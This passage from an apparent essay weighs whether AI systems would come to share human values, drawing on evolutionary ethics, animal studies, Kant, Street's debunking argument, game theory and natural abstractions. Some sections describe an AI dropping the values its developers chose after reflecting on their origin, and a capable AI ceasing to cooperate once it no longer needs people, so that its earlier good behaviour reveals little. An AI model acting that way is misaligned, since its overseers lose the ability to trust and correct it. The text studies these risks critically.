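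Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness also depended on timing. Our ancestors needed allies, mates and family before they were clever enough to handle these relationships by explicit reasoning. Evolution gave them rough feelings instead, and these blurred together into a general goodwill that can extend to anyone. A species that was good at mathematics before it formed large groups might have evolved much more exact motives. Its members might care about a relative who shares half their ancestry, care less about one who shares an eighth, and cooperate with everyone else only by explicit agreement.

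In their view, gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a neural network, has no such shortcut. At the start of training, the network has nothing like a human brain to use as a model of people, so it has to learn about them from scratch. It has no toes or pain signals, for example, so it can't predict that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a robot arm, which someone who knew only human arms might expect to be full of blood. The robot arm works without blood, and they think a machine could likewise predict pain without minding it.

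They are more hopeful about aliens. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. But they still think such kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account explains why we can feel other people's pain, but it explains less well whose pain we feel. Darwin raised the same problem with Adam Smith's view that the sight of suffering moves us because it revives memories of our own. He objected that we sympathise far more with someone we love than with someone we don't care about, although seeing either in pain should revive the same memories. Soldiers and torturers have the brains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and many of them learn to ignore the pain they feel when they see others suffer. So something besides the similarity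 of brains must direct our sympathy. Darwin suggested that it was membership of the same community.

The argument about gradient descent is most convincing for the start of training. By the end of pretraining, a language model has learned a good deal about how people react to stubbed toes. Developers then train it to speak as an assistant, a character that talks much like a person. People used themselves as a model of others, and a language model might do the reverse, using some of the same internal patterns for the assistant as for the people it has read about. Nobody can tell from human evolution alone whether any concern for others would come with those patterns.

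### Two replies

The historian of science Robert Richards agrees that our morality comes from an evolved capacity but denies that morality could have been radically different. In a 2019 talk, *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, he argued that we cannot coherently conceive of an alien morality fundamentally different from our own.

This sounds too strong, since Darwin's bees seem easy to conceive of. An earlier paper, *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), suggests how Richards might answer. In it he counts an act as moral if the agent intends to act out of regard for the community's welfare. He compares this concern, which evolution supplies, to the syntax of a language. Culture supplies the meanings, including who belongs to the community and what is good for it. His example is an Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for everyone's sake. The priest has a terrible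 belief about what helps people, but he has the same basic motive as a doctor, and the bee-people could have it too.

Richards can therefore say that every moral system has the same foundation, but partly because he would not call anything without that foundation a moral system. On his account, an intelligent creature with no concern for any community would have no morality, but it could still exist. Bostrom's AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand would be an example. Aliens that fully shared our moral syntax might also exclude us from their community, much as the priest's concern for his community did not protect the virgin.

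In *Terrestrial and Extraterrestrial Altruism*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston (2014) compares ethics with science, accepting that both are human activities that depend on evolved brains. But people have used those brains to discover things far beyond what their bodies can sense, such as pulsars and the structure of atoms, and chemists on another planet would have to balance their equations as ours do. He thinks the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. The rule doesn't depend on human bodies or the environment where humans evolved, so it could apply to any creature that can be made worse off.

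Rolston's comparison is a good answer to the claim that an evolved mind can only have local ideas. It is less clear what would correct a mistaken moral belief the way a failed experiment corrects a mistaken theory. Rolston points to the major religions, which spread concern for others across tribes and continents in a way that he thinks neither genes nor local custom can explain. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same history. They argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that the movement against slavery owed a lot to the Christian belief that God made all people, and that Christianity spread partly because the same belief led Christians to send out missionaries. Another species might never have had such a religion, or might have reacted to it differently. Both readings fit the facts, because we have the history of only one human species to study.

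Aliens might also not follow a moral principle that applies to them. Rolston imagines visitors who enslave humans to build a space station. He says we would tell them about universal human rights and condemn them if they ignored us. We might be right to condemn them, but the humans would still be slaves. Rolston also says we can expect superior intellects to reach moral convictions like ours. To support that, he would need to show that such minds would both discover the principle and care about it.

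### Helping in other species

Biologists can't study aliens, but they can check whether anything like human kindness has appeared in other animals. Darwin collected stories of it, including one about an old, completely blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah that was so fat its companions must have been feeding it. He also admitted that herds sometimes drive out wounded animals or gore them to death. Researchers have since studied the question with experiments.

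Vampire bats can starve within about three days of their last meal, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. For *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson kept a captive group of related and unrelated bats that all knew each other. On 48 days over two years, they kept one bat away from food and then returned it hungry to the group, testing 20 bats in all. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat, which mattered 8.5 times as much as whether they were related. The bats were unrelated in 64% of the pairs that shared food. Donors started the sharing more often than the hungry bats did, so the donors were not just giving in to pestering.

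These bats are good partners, but they may not care about each other's hunger as such, since natural selection can favour a bat that feeds its usual partners regardless of what it feels.

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, came closer to testing concern. They put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube that only the free rat could open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door and kept opening it, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups where the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, the free rats usually opened both tubes and left the other rat 1.5 chips on average.

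Critics suspected the rats just wanted company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, found that rats did not learn to open the door if the freed rat came out into a separate compartment. But Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel (2020), in *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, reported that rats did learn to release a companion from a pool of water when the two could not meet afterwards. So a wish for company probably explains some but not all of the helping.

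A later experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014), *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, bears on Darwin's objection to Smith. Rats freed strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of a strain they had never met. Those that had lived with one rat of the other strain also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised from birth among another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Whom the rats helped depended on which strains they had lived with. Similarity of brains cannot explain this, because all of them had much the same kind of brain.

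The evidence that animals mind unfairness is much weaker. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, trained five female capuchin monkeys to hand back a token in exchange for a slice of cucumber. The monkeys nearly always traded if their neighbour also got cucumber. If the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkeys often refused to trade or threw the cucumber away. Later studies reported similar behaviour in dogs, crows and other animals, but many found no such effect.

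A monkey that has just seen a grape may only be disappointed to get cucumber. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (2017), Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did. The presence of another chimpanzee made no difference, though it should have if the chimpanzees minded being treated worse than others.

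Oded Ritov and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, then combined data from 23 studies, with more than 60,000 observations of 18 species. They found no sign that animals refuse food because another animal is getting something better. Their analysis covers only experiments in which an animal can accept or refuse what it is offered, so animals might still show a dislike of unfairness in some other way. But even the original result was only about monkeys that got the worse deal, and a sense of fairness would also have to trouble the monkeys that got the better one.

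### Cooperation or morality?

Bats, rats, monkeys and humans are all mammals. They inherited mothers' care for their young from a common ancestor, and later evolution may have extended the same feelings to other companions, so their helpfulness is not fully independent evidence. Birds are a better test because their ancestors separated from those of mammals more than 300 million years ago.

*Parrots Voluntarily Help Each Other to Obtain Food Rewards* (Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern, 2020) describes an experiment with pairs of parrots in neighbouring compartments. One bird had tokens but couldn't exchange them for food, while the other could exchange tokens but had none. Seven of eight African grey parrots passed tokens to their neighbour in the first session, before they could have learned that the favour might be returned. Blue-headed macaws passed hardly any. Helping has therefore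 probably evolved more than once, but it doesn't appear in every intelligent, social animal.

Darwin used honeybees to argue that other minds would not necessarily come to share our values. Honeybees evolved some of the closest cooperation on Earth, separately from mammals and birds. If we counted only how often cooperation has evolved, they would be strong evidence that other minds will come to share our values. Workers feed larvae that are not their own and die defending the hive, but they also drive their brothers out to starve when winter comes.

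Independent evolution is therefore evidence that minds converge on cooperating with relatives and partners, but much weaker evidence that they converge on morality. The bats mostly fed bats that had fed them, and the rats helped only the kinds of rat they had lived with. Sharing human values, even by the modest standard, means caring about creatures that can suffer, whether or not they belong to one's group or can return help. Humans often fail at this too, but many give money to strangers they will never meet, and some try to improve the lives of farmed chickens. No other species is known to do anything similar on purpose.

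The evidence from animals counts against the idea that concern for others was a single lucky accident. The rats suggest that a fairly simple mind can come to treat another's distress as something to end, and that ordinary experience can lead it to help a wider range of others. But the rats could already feel distress and liked company when the experiments began, while a neural network has neither trait at the start of training.

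## The view that reason or social life would lead any mind to similar values

A machine that starts out with no distress of its own and no liking for company might still come to share human values. It might reason its way to them, if moral conclusions follow from premises that any thinker has to accept. Or it might learn them by living among others, if creatures that share a world need something like fairness and trust. Either route could work without the other, so each needs its own argument.

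### Morality for any rational being

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument that reason would lead any mind to similar values. In the preface to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans. He thought the basis of duty had to lie in reason itself, not in human nature or circumstances. If he was right, an intelligent alien or machine would have the same basic duties we do, whatever its body was like.

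Kant tests an action by asking whether the agent could will that everyone act on the same principle. He imagines a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone in need did that, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. The liar relies on other people keeping a rule that he breaks. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's senses or body, so it would apply equally to a machine that bought electricity on credit and never meant to pay.

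Kant's argument for helping others, however, depends on what an agent needs. He imagines a prosperous man who harms nobody but won't help anybody either. Kant admits that humanity could survive if everyone lived like that, but he says the man can't consistently will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. A machine that could repair itself and never expected to need help might consistently will such a world. So by this test, rational beings with different needs could have different duties, and we would very much want a powerful machine to recognise the duty to help.

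Some modern Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue instead that people who treat their goals as worth pursuing implicitly value their own capacity to choose goals, and must then value the same capacity in everyone else. Critics doubt the last step, because valuing one's own choices does not obviously require valuing other people's. The first step could also fail for a machine. Bostrom's sand-counter might treat its count as worth finishing without supposing that its own choice had anything to do with the count's worth.

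Kantian morality also mainly protects beings that can reason. Kant objected to cruelty to animals chiefly because he thought it made people crueller to one another. A machine that adopted all his views might see little wrong with keeping hens in tiny cages. It would then fall short of this report's standard, which covers every creature that can suffer.

### Knowing and caring

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Some compare morality with mathematics. A bat that could do arithmetic would find that 7 is a prime number, and so would a machine whose only input was a keyboard. If "torturing people for fun is wrong" is true in the same way, a good enough inquirer might find that out too.

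As with Rolston's alien visitors, though, the discovery would also have to motivate the machine strongly enough to outweigh its other goals. Many people, for example, believe they should give more to charity but don't.

Philosophers called internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think a person could make the judgment without having any such motivation. Even if internalism is true, it may only change how we describe minds that lack this motivation, without making convergence more likely. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that knows every fact a moral philosopher knows and predicts every moral verdict correctly, but has no motivation to act on those verdicts. An internalist would say that the machine had not really made a moral judgment, and an externalist would say that it had, but it would behave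 the same way in either case.

### Street's dilemma

It is also unclear whether even humans could have discovered moral truths that hold independently of what anyone values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that if such truths existed, we would have little reason to think we had found them.

Street starts from the observation that people across cultures tend to think they have a reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return a favour. She asks us to imagine the opposite judgments, such as that someone's kindness is a reason to harm them. Creatures that thought this way would leave few descendants. She infers that natural selection has influenced human values enormously, though indirectly. It acted on basic tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and these tendencies influenced the judgments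 people made once they had language. She allows that culture and reflection have also mattered, and describes her evolutionary story as speculative.

A realist then has to explain how this influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, we are like sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides steer the boat, and who would reach it only by luck. In that case, most of our moral beliefs would probably be wrong, which few realists want to accept.

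The obvious reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she points out that reflection always tests some value judgments against others. Someone who concludes that slavery is wrong because slaves suffer has relied on the judgment that suffering is bad. If natural selection distorted all the judgments we began with, reflection can only correct some distorted judgments with others.

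The realist could instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths, as cheetahs survived because they could run. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, in which the feeling that we should return a favour works much like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. The feeling connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors have surviving children. It would have helped them whether or not it was true that we should return favours, so moral truths add nothing to the explanation.

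Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. On one view of this kind, a person's reasons are whatever they would judge them to be once all their judgments fitted together. Two minds that started with different attitudes could then reason perfectly and reach different answers, and neither would be mistaken. Street imagines humans who had evolved more like lions. Men would often feel called upon to kill children who were not theirs, and the children's mothers would not hold it against them. She expects that their considered moral views would also differ from ours, in ways that loosely matched these feelings.

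Her point about reflection matters for AI even if the rest of her argument fails. A machine also needs some initial evaluations before it can assess others, so flawless logic alone won't give it good values. But a mind's initial values need not determine its later ones. For example, people who began with loyalty to their own families have gone on to found charities for strangers abroad.

### Three realist replies

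*Moral lottery* (2011), a realist's reply to Street, grants that if natural causes led us to roughly true moral beliefs, that was a happy coincidence. It holds that we should still decide what to believe by working out how everything we find plausible best fits together. That may be a reasonable way for us to keep our beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone else was as lucky. A realist who accepts this should expect many minds with a different history to be wrong about morality, and perhaps to stay wrong however carefully they reflect.

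In his book *Robust Ethics*, the philosopher Erik Wielenberg tries to reduce the luck involved in having true moral beliefs. He proposes that the same mental faculties give people moral rights and cause them to believe they have those rights. The beliefs would then match the truth even though neither causes the other, much as a fever and a rash occur together when one virus causes both.

Wielenberg also doubts that Street's imagined species are possible. He notes that lions and bonobos lack the nuclear family, in passages from the book that Searle (2015) quotes in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* He suggests that a species with moral beliefs like ours would need a different evolutionary path from theirs. On Searle's reading, the long human childhood is crucial, because children who take so many years to grow up need two parents and other helpers. Wielenberg says social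 insects differ from us so much that it is hard to judge whether the laws of nature would allow a moral species of that kind.

This warning is fair, because Darwin's bees with a conscience may be impossible even though they are easy to describe. But Adam Lloyd Johnson, a Christian critic, argues in Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* that evolution has branched in many directions, and he finds it hard to see why no branch could lead to a species as intelligent as ours with different moral beliefs. Real honeybees are also a problem for an explanation based on shared childcare, since they share it and still drive out their brothers.

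Searle had hoped Wielenberg would succeed, but he thinks the reply's implications are too hard to accept. If only creatures with long childhoods and devoted carers can perceive moral truth, humans might be the only species in the universe that can. An AI might have no real childhood, because it could learn a skill once and copy it into other fully grown AIs. Wielenberg's reply would then protect human moral knowledge by tying it to features of human life that a machine lacks. Searle would prefer moral truth to be more like mathematics, which minds with a different history could also discover.

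A third reply is to give up some of our moral beliefs and defend the rest. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves, but it has more trouble explaining why anyone would care as much about a stranger as about themselves, so perhaps that concern comes from reason.

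This is the most promising reply for convergence, because a machine could presumably follow the same reasoning and might even become kinder than the people who built it. But people's impartial concern may instead come from an evolved sympathy for those close to them, which they extend for the sake of consistency when they notice that strangers suffer in the same way. A machine without any sympathy would have nothing to extend, and could be consistent while caring about nobody.

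### When an AI meets these arguments

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider what might happen if an advanced AI took arguments like Street's seriously. Philosophers call these debunking arguments because they use a belief's origin to undermine the grounds for holding it. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer be justified in holding it.

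An AI that applied this reasoning to everything it valued might drop the values its developers most wanted it to keep. Dale and Saad expect that developers would struggle to prevent this. Developers could try to remove the relevant ideas from the training data, but those ideas appear throughout it in many wordings. A capable system might also notice that the ideas were missing, and conclude that people would hide an argument only if it gave the system good reason to change.

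Teaching the AI to respond to some debunking arguments has its own risks. An AI that had rightly learned to discard a prejudice against other species because it came from human tribalism might then stop valuing friends and family for the same reason. It would also have a more direct reason than we do to doubt its values, because it would know that fallible humans helped choose them.

Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little. If it wrongly resists a sound argument, people can correct it later, whereas one bad revision could make a safe machine dangerous. They tentatively propose a parliament of AIs with deliberately different outlooks, which could act only if a majority, or perhaps all, of its members agreed. They suggest testing this with three versions of one language model, such as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender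 of common sense. Researchers would show them fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person who, unknown to them, does not exist, in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would block the killing.

The parliament would be safe only if its members made different mistakes, and three versions of one model could easily share a flaw. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that doing nothing can be unsafe, such as when driving on a highway. But their caution makes sense. If reason reliably led every mind to good values, developers would not need to slow down an AI's moral reasoning.

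### Campolo's experiment

Michele Campolo, who works on machine ethics, would rather let machines reason freely and see what they come to value. In *Free agents*, he describes an AI that starts with a way of scoring situations that its designer chose, and learns about the world by acting in it. It can also take "mental actions" in a private workspace, such as loading information, changing it or comparing it with a memory. It learns to reason by discovering which sequences of these actions are useful. Unusually, it can then use its reasoning to revise the scores, so it may end up valuing something its designer never had in mind.

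Campolo expects that some of these agents would start thinking about ethics much as people do. An agent that understands why it acts as it does can see that it could pursue other goals. It may then ask whether any goal matters more than the rest, or whether anything is worth doing. He thinks a lot would depend on the agent's surroundings. In a very simple world, reasoning would bring no advantage, so the agent would never learn it. Creatures that felt neither pleasure nor pain might never form the ideas of good and bad. A person who had always been alone on Earth might form those ideas but never apply them to a group.

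Campolo proposes building such agents with different starting biases, putting them in different environments and seeing how much their conclusions overlap. They might all agree, for example, that reducing everyone's pain is better than increasing it. He thinks that if many varied AIs decided that nothing was valuable, we should accept that morality is subjective and centred on humans. In that case, a mind would need something besides reasoning to develop a morality, such as empathy, a history that rewarded cooperation, or perhaps experiences of its own.

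The proposal is welcome because few claims about moral convergence come with a test, but the results would be hard to interpret. Agents that found nothing valuable might have reasoned badly, and agents that agreed with us might have copied us. In the comments on *Free agents*, one reader notes that people around the world have also converged on Coca-Cola and jeans. The same reader mentions the legend of the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures, in which some seventy translators working separately all produced the same text. Their agreement is impressive only because they could not copy one another, and Campolo's agents would likewise need to be isolated from human opinion. Yet he suspects that the only efficient way to build them may be to start from language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human opinion.

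Another reader doubts that agents would adopt the values they learn about, citing only anecdotes about attempts to teach sociopaths to care about other people. In these stories, the sociopaths came to understand others better and used that knowledge to manipulate them. The reader also considers the designer's initial scores extremely important. Campolo replied that he expects some convergence from different starting points but does not know how much.

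### Cruz's argument from shared life

The second route does not rely on moral truths. Cruz (2019) argues in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* that people worry too much about alien values because they imagine intelligence as separate from a body and a society. He draws on research into embodied cognition, which studies thinking as something an organism does together with its body and surroundings. In one example, the nerve cells that a leech uses for swimming fire too slowly when researchers cut the system off from its normal surroundings, but the leech swims well with the usual feedback from water. Similarly, a ship's navigator thinks partly with instruments and crewmates. Cruz would also count a machine as embodied if it perceived a virtual world as if it had a body there.

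Cruz then sets out three conditions that he believes gave rise to human morality. Resources are finite, so one agent's goals can conflict with another's. Individuals can't flourish fully without working together. And the world is full of tools, buildings, knowledge and customs that people share, so a newcomer has to fit in to make use of them. He argues that any machine with general intelligence would live under these conditions too and would develop the same moral foundations. He thinks AIs will probably differ in their values no more than humans do.

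Cruz ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence, though bonobos, dolphins and African grey parrots have serious mental advantages over them. Dogs respond to our emotions, look us in the eye and are at ease in our homes, and he thinks any real AI would have to be similar.

But dogs fit in so well partly because people bred them to, as Cruz acknowledges. Rats and pigeons have lived in human cities for thousands of years and show little sign of adopting our norms. So the example supports the idea that people can shape another mind to suit them, but not that any intelligent creature living among us will come to share our morality.

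Part of the argument's conclusion also follows from its definition of intelligence. Cruz writes that an intelligence too far from ours "will not seem like intelligence to us". If we call a machine intelligent only when it shares our moral outlook, then all intelligent machines will share it by definition. A machine that could empty every bank account in Europe would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent. Cruz could reply that no machine will get that far without understanding people, but a machine could use that understanding to cheat them, as con artists do.

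Even a machine that lived under Cruz's three conditions would need only norms of some kind, and these might differ from ours. Cruz says that two agents who want the same resource might fight, deceive each other, divide it or change their goals. He points out that each of these involves taking the other agent into account. That is true, but an agent can do so without caring about the other's interests, as a burglar does with a homeowner. Pirates in the early eighteenth century lived under all three conditions. They needed one another, and some crews signed articles that divided the loot, banned fighting on board and compensated men who lost a limb. These rules were in some ways fairer than a navy's, but they did not protect the merchant sailors the pirates robbed.

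### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows when needing others is enough to keep an agent cooperating. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

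The same players may do better if they meet repeatedly. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It can stand for the player's patience or for the chance that there will be a next round. Points two rounds away count *w*² as much as points now, and so on. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever.

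A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Cooperating does at least as well as defecting if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

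Neither player needs to care about the other. They could have different senses, bodies and final goals, as long as both have a use for points. So very different minds can have good reason to keep their agreements. But these players share a means, rather than final goals, because each cooperates only for the sake of later rounds and would defect if it knew that the current round was the last.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either. If each player expects the other always to defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so they may never start cooperating.

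They may also settle on an unfair bargain. Suppose one player defects every second round and the other always cooperates, and both will defect forever if anyone departs from this pattern. The first player averages 4 points a round. The second averages 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point it would get if both always defected. If both value a point in the next round at about 0.85 or more of a point now, neither gains by breaking the pattern, so the norm is stable even though the first player exploits the second.

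### When one side does not need the other

So far, both players have had something to lose if cooperation ended. Suppose instead that one player is so capable that it could take 5 now and still earn 3 a round on its own afterwards. Defecting is then worth 5 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*). Cooperating is still worth 3 / (1 − *w*), or 3 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*), so defecting is better by 2 points whatever the value of *w*. Greater patience would not make cooperating the better choice, because the stronger player earns 3 in every later round either way.

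In intermediate cases, where the stronger player would earn *x* points a round after defecting, cooperation holds only when *w* is at least 2 / (5 − *x*).

| Points per round after defecting | Weight on the future needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | no weight is enough |

A machine could therefore stop cooperating without any change in its values. At first it might depend on people for electricity, repairs and income, and keep every agreement. As it learned to provide these things for itself, it would gain less from cooperating, until it had no reason to continue. People could have learned very little from its years of good behaviour about what it would do next. One commenter on *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* similarly says that game theory favours cooperation and ethics only if power and intelligence are not too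 unequal.

Weak parties have some defences that a two-player game leaves out. A rich man who robs a beggar may lose his friends, customers and liberty because other people punish him. Several AIs of roughly equal power might hold one another to agreements in the same way. But the agreements would protect humans only if enough of the AIs wanted them to. Pirates, for example, strictly enforced rules among themselves while robbing everyone else.

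In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but that the rules of justice would not apply between us, because those rules exist because they are useful to both sides. If machines became far more powerful than people, we would be in the position of those creatures, and our safety would depend on whether the machines cared about us for our own sake.

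Social life might still help produce that kind of care. A machine that depended on others while its values were forming might come to want their good for its own sake, as Sotala's child comes to want to share, and might keep wanting it after it no longer needed them. But the game gives no reason to expect this, because a player that only calculates earns as many points as one that cares.

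## The view that a shared world gives minds shared concepts

A machine needs some idea of what is good for people before it can want that for its own sake. Some researchers expect capable machines to pick up this idea more or less automatically, because machines and people live in the same world and any good learner will find the same patterns in it. If they are right, a machine with very different senses from ours could still have concepts like "tree", "promise" and "pain". The people who train it could use these concepts in trying to make it kind, though the concepts alone would not make it so.

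### Why a learner would think in trees

John Wentworth calls concepts of this kind natural abstractions. In *Alignment By Default*, an essay from 2020, he explains the idea with trees.

A computer that simulated a forest molecule by molecule could predict everything the trees would do, but nothing in the program would stand for "tree". Someone who wanted to find the trees would have to work out which molecules belong together. In neural networks, by contrast, researchers often find that a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, becomes active when there is a tree in the picture, even if nobody trained the network to label trees.

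Wentworth's explanation is that a network can't track every molecule and doesn't need to. Most facts about a tree make no difference to anything far away. The exact position of a molecule in the bark affects the air next to it, but random movements in the air soon drown out the effect. But if you know that the tree is a tall oak in full leaf, you can predict shade on the path, acorns in the autumn and roughly what the next oak will look like. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters far away, drops the rest, and stays much the same however we define "far away". A network with limited memory will predict better if it uses such summaries, so Wentworth expects many different networks to learn the same ones.

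The concepts a learner has still depend partly on what it has encountered. Wentworth has said that people who have never met snow probably have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they moved somewhere snowy. He expects the same of people faced with an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until computers become large enough to use concepts that cannot fit in a human head.

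Wentworth and Lorell (2025) made part of this argument precise in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be sure of translating its variable into the other's terms. Roughly, the variable must account for everything that separate parts of the data reveal about one another, and each part alone must be enough to work out the variable.

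Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we split 2,000 flips into two batches. We can estimate the 70% well from either batch. Once we know that figure, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. The coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions, and the theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. The result of the seventeenth flip doesn't meet both conditions, because we couldn't work it out from the batch that doesn't include it.

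This guarantee only covers agents that agree in their predictions about the same observations. A bat and a person in the same wood observe different things, so the theorem applies at most to what both can detect. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people observe, so its overlap with us is much larger than the bat's.

### From trees to human values

Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Human values seem an unlikely natural abstraction, because evolution left us with a jumble of drives, but he replies that a tree's cells are also a jumble and "tree" is still a useful summary. We can safely predict that a stranger in another city doesn't want her children to be hit by a bus, even though we know nothing about her neurons.

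In 2020 Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict things, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training would get a system to act on that representation. He put the chance of both at about 10%. He halved that to about 5% for the long run, because the first well-behaved AI would also have to help people make its more powerful successors safe.

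He later explained that the 70% was about the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. Two parents may understand privacy and agree that reading someone's diary invades it, but disagree about whether it is acceptable to read their daughter's. A machine could share the parents' concept of privacy, but there might be no natural concept of how much privacy matters to humans that it could also learn.

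This is less of a problem by the modest standard used here. To give weight to how life goes for creatures that can suffer, a machine needs good concepts of suffering and of those creatures, but it doesn't need to know how every culture ranks privacy against safety. It might still lack a good concept of suffering if Yudkowsky is right that machines are least likely to share concepts that refer back to the mind using them, since "suffering" may be one of those.

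### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth argued mostly from what a good predictor would need. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured what networks had learned. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they proposed that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, so a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on sentences might both learn to represent those objects.

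Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. First, many ways of representing pictures will work if a network only has to tell cats from dogs, but far fewer will work if it must also judge distances, recognise faces and read signs. Second, larger networks can represent more things, so they are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks, so large networks should not each end up with a different complicated solution.

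They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. This training pushes the similarity between observations *a* and *b* towards a particular value, apart from a constant:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a* given *b*) / P(*a*) ]

Suppose gulls appear in 1% of all photographs, but in 20% of those taken within a minute of a photograph of a harbour. Gulls are then 20 times as common in those photographs as they are overall. If photographs and captions correspond one to one, the same ratio holds for the captions, so a network trained on the captions will learn the same similarities as one trained on the photographs.

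The proof depends on that one-to-one match, which real captions and photographs don't have. "A gull" fits many photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggested that when two inputs carry different information, agreement between the networks will rise only as far as the shared information allows.

Huh and colleagues drew their evidence from existing networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks represented images in more similar ways. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks, although the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflected strong agreement hidden by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

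### How to score agreement

A network turns each item into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Similar items are close together. We can compare two networks by checking whether an item has the same neighbours in both. We can't compare the positions directly, because the two spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score does this. For each of *n* items, find its *k* nearest neighbours in network A and its *k* nearest in network B. Count how many are on both lists, divide by *k*, and average over all the items:

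score = (1/*n*) × Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

Here N_A(*i*) is the list for item *i* in network A, and the bars count the items in both lists. Suppose one network processes photographs of six things, another processes captions for them, and we look at only the nearest neighbour of each (*k* = 1).

| Item | Nearest by photograph | Nearest by caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf | poodle | no |
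| Wolf | husky | husky | yes |
| Poodle | husky | husky | yes |
| Fire engine | red bus | ambulance | no |
| Red bus | fire engine | fire engine | yes |
| Ambulance | red bus | fire engine | no |

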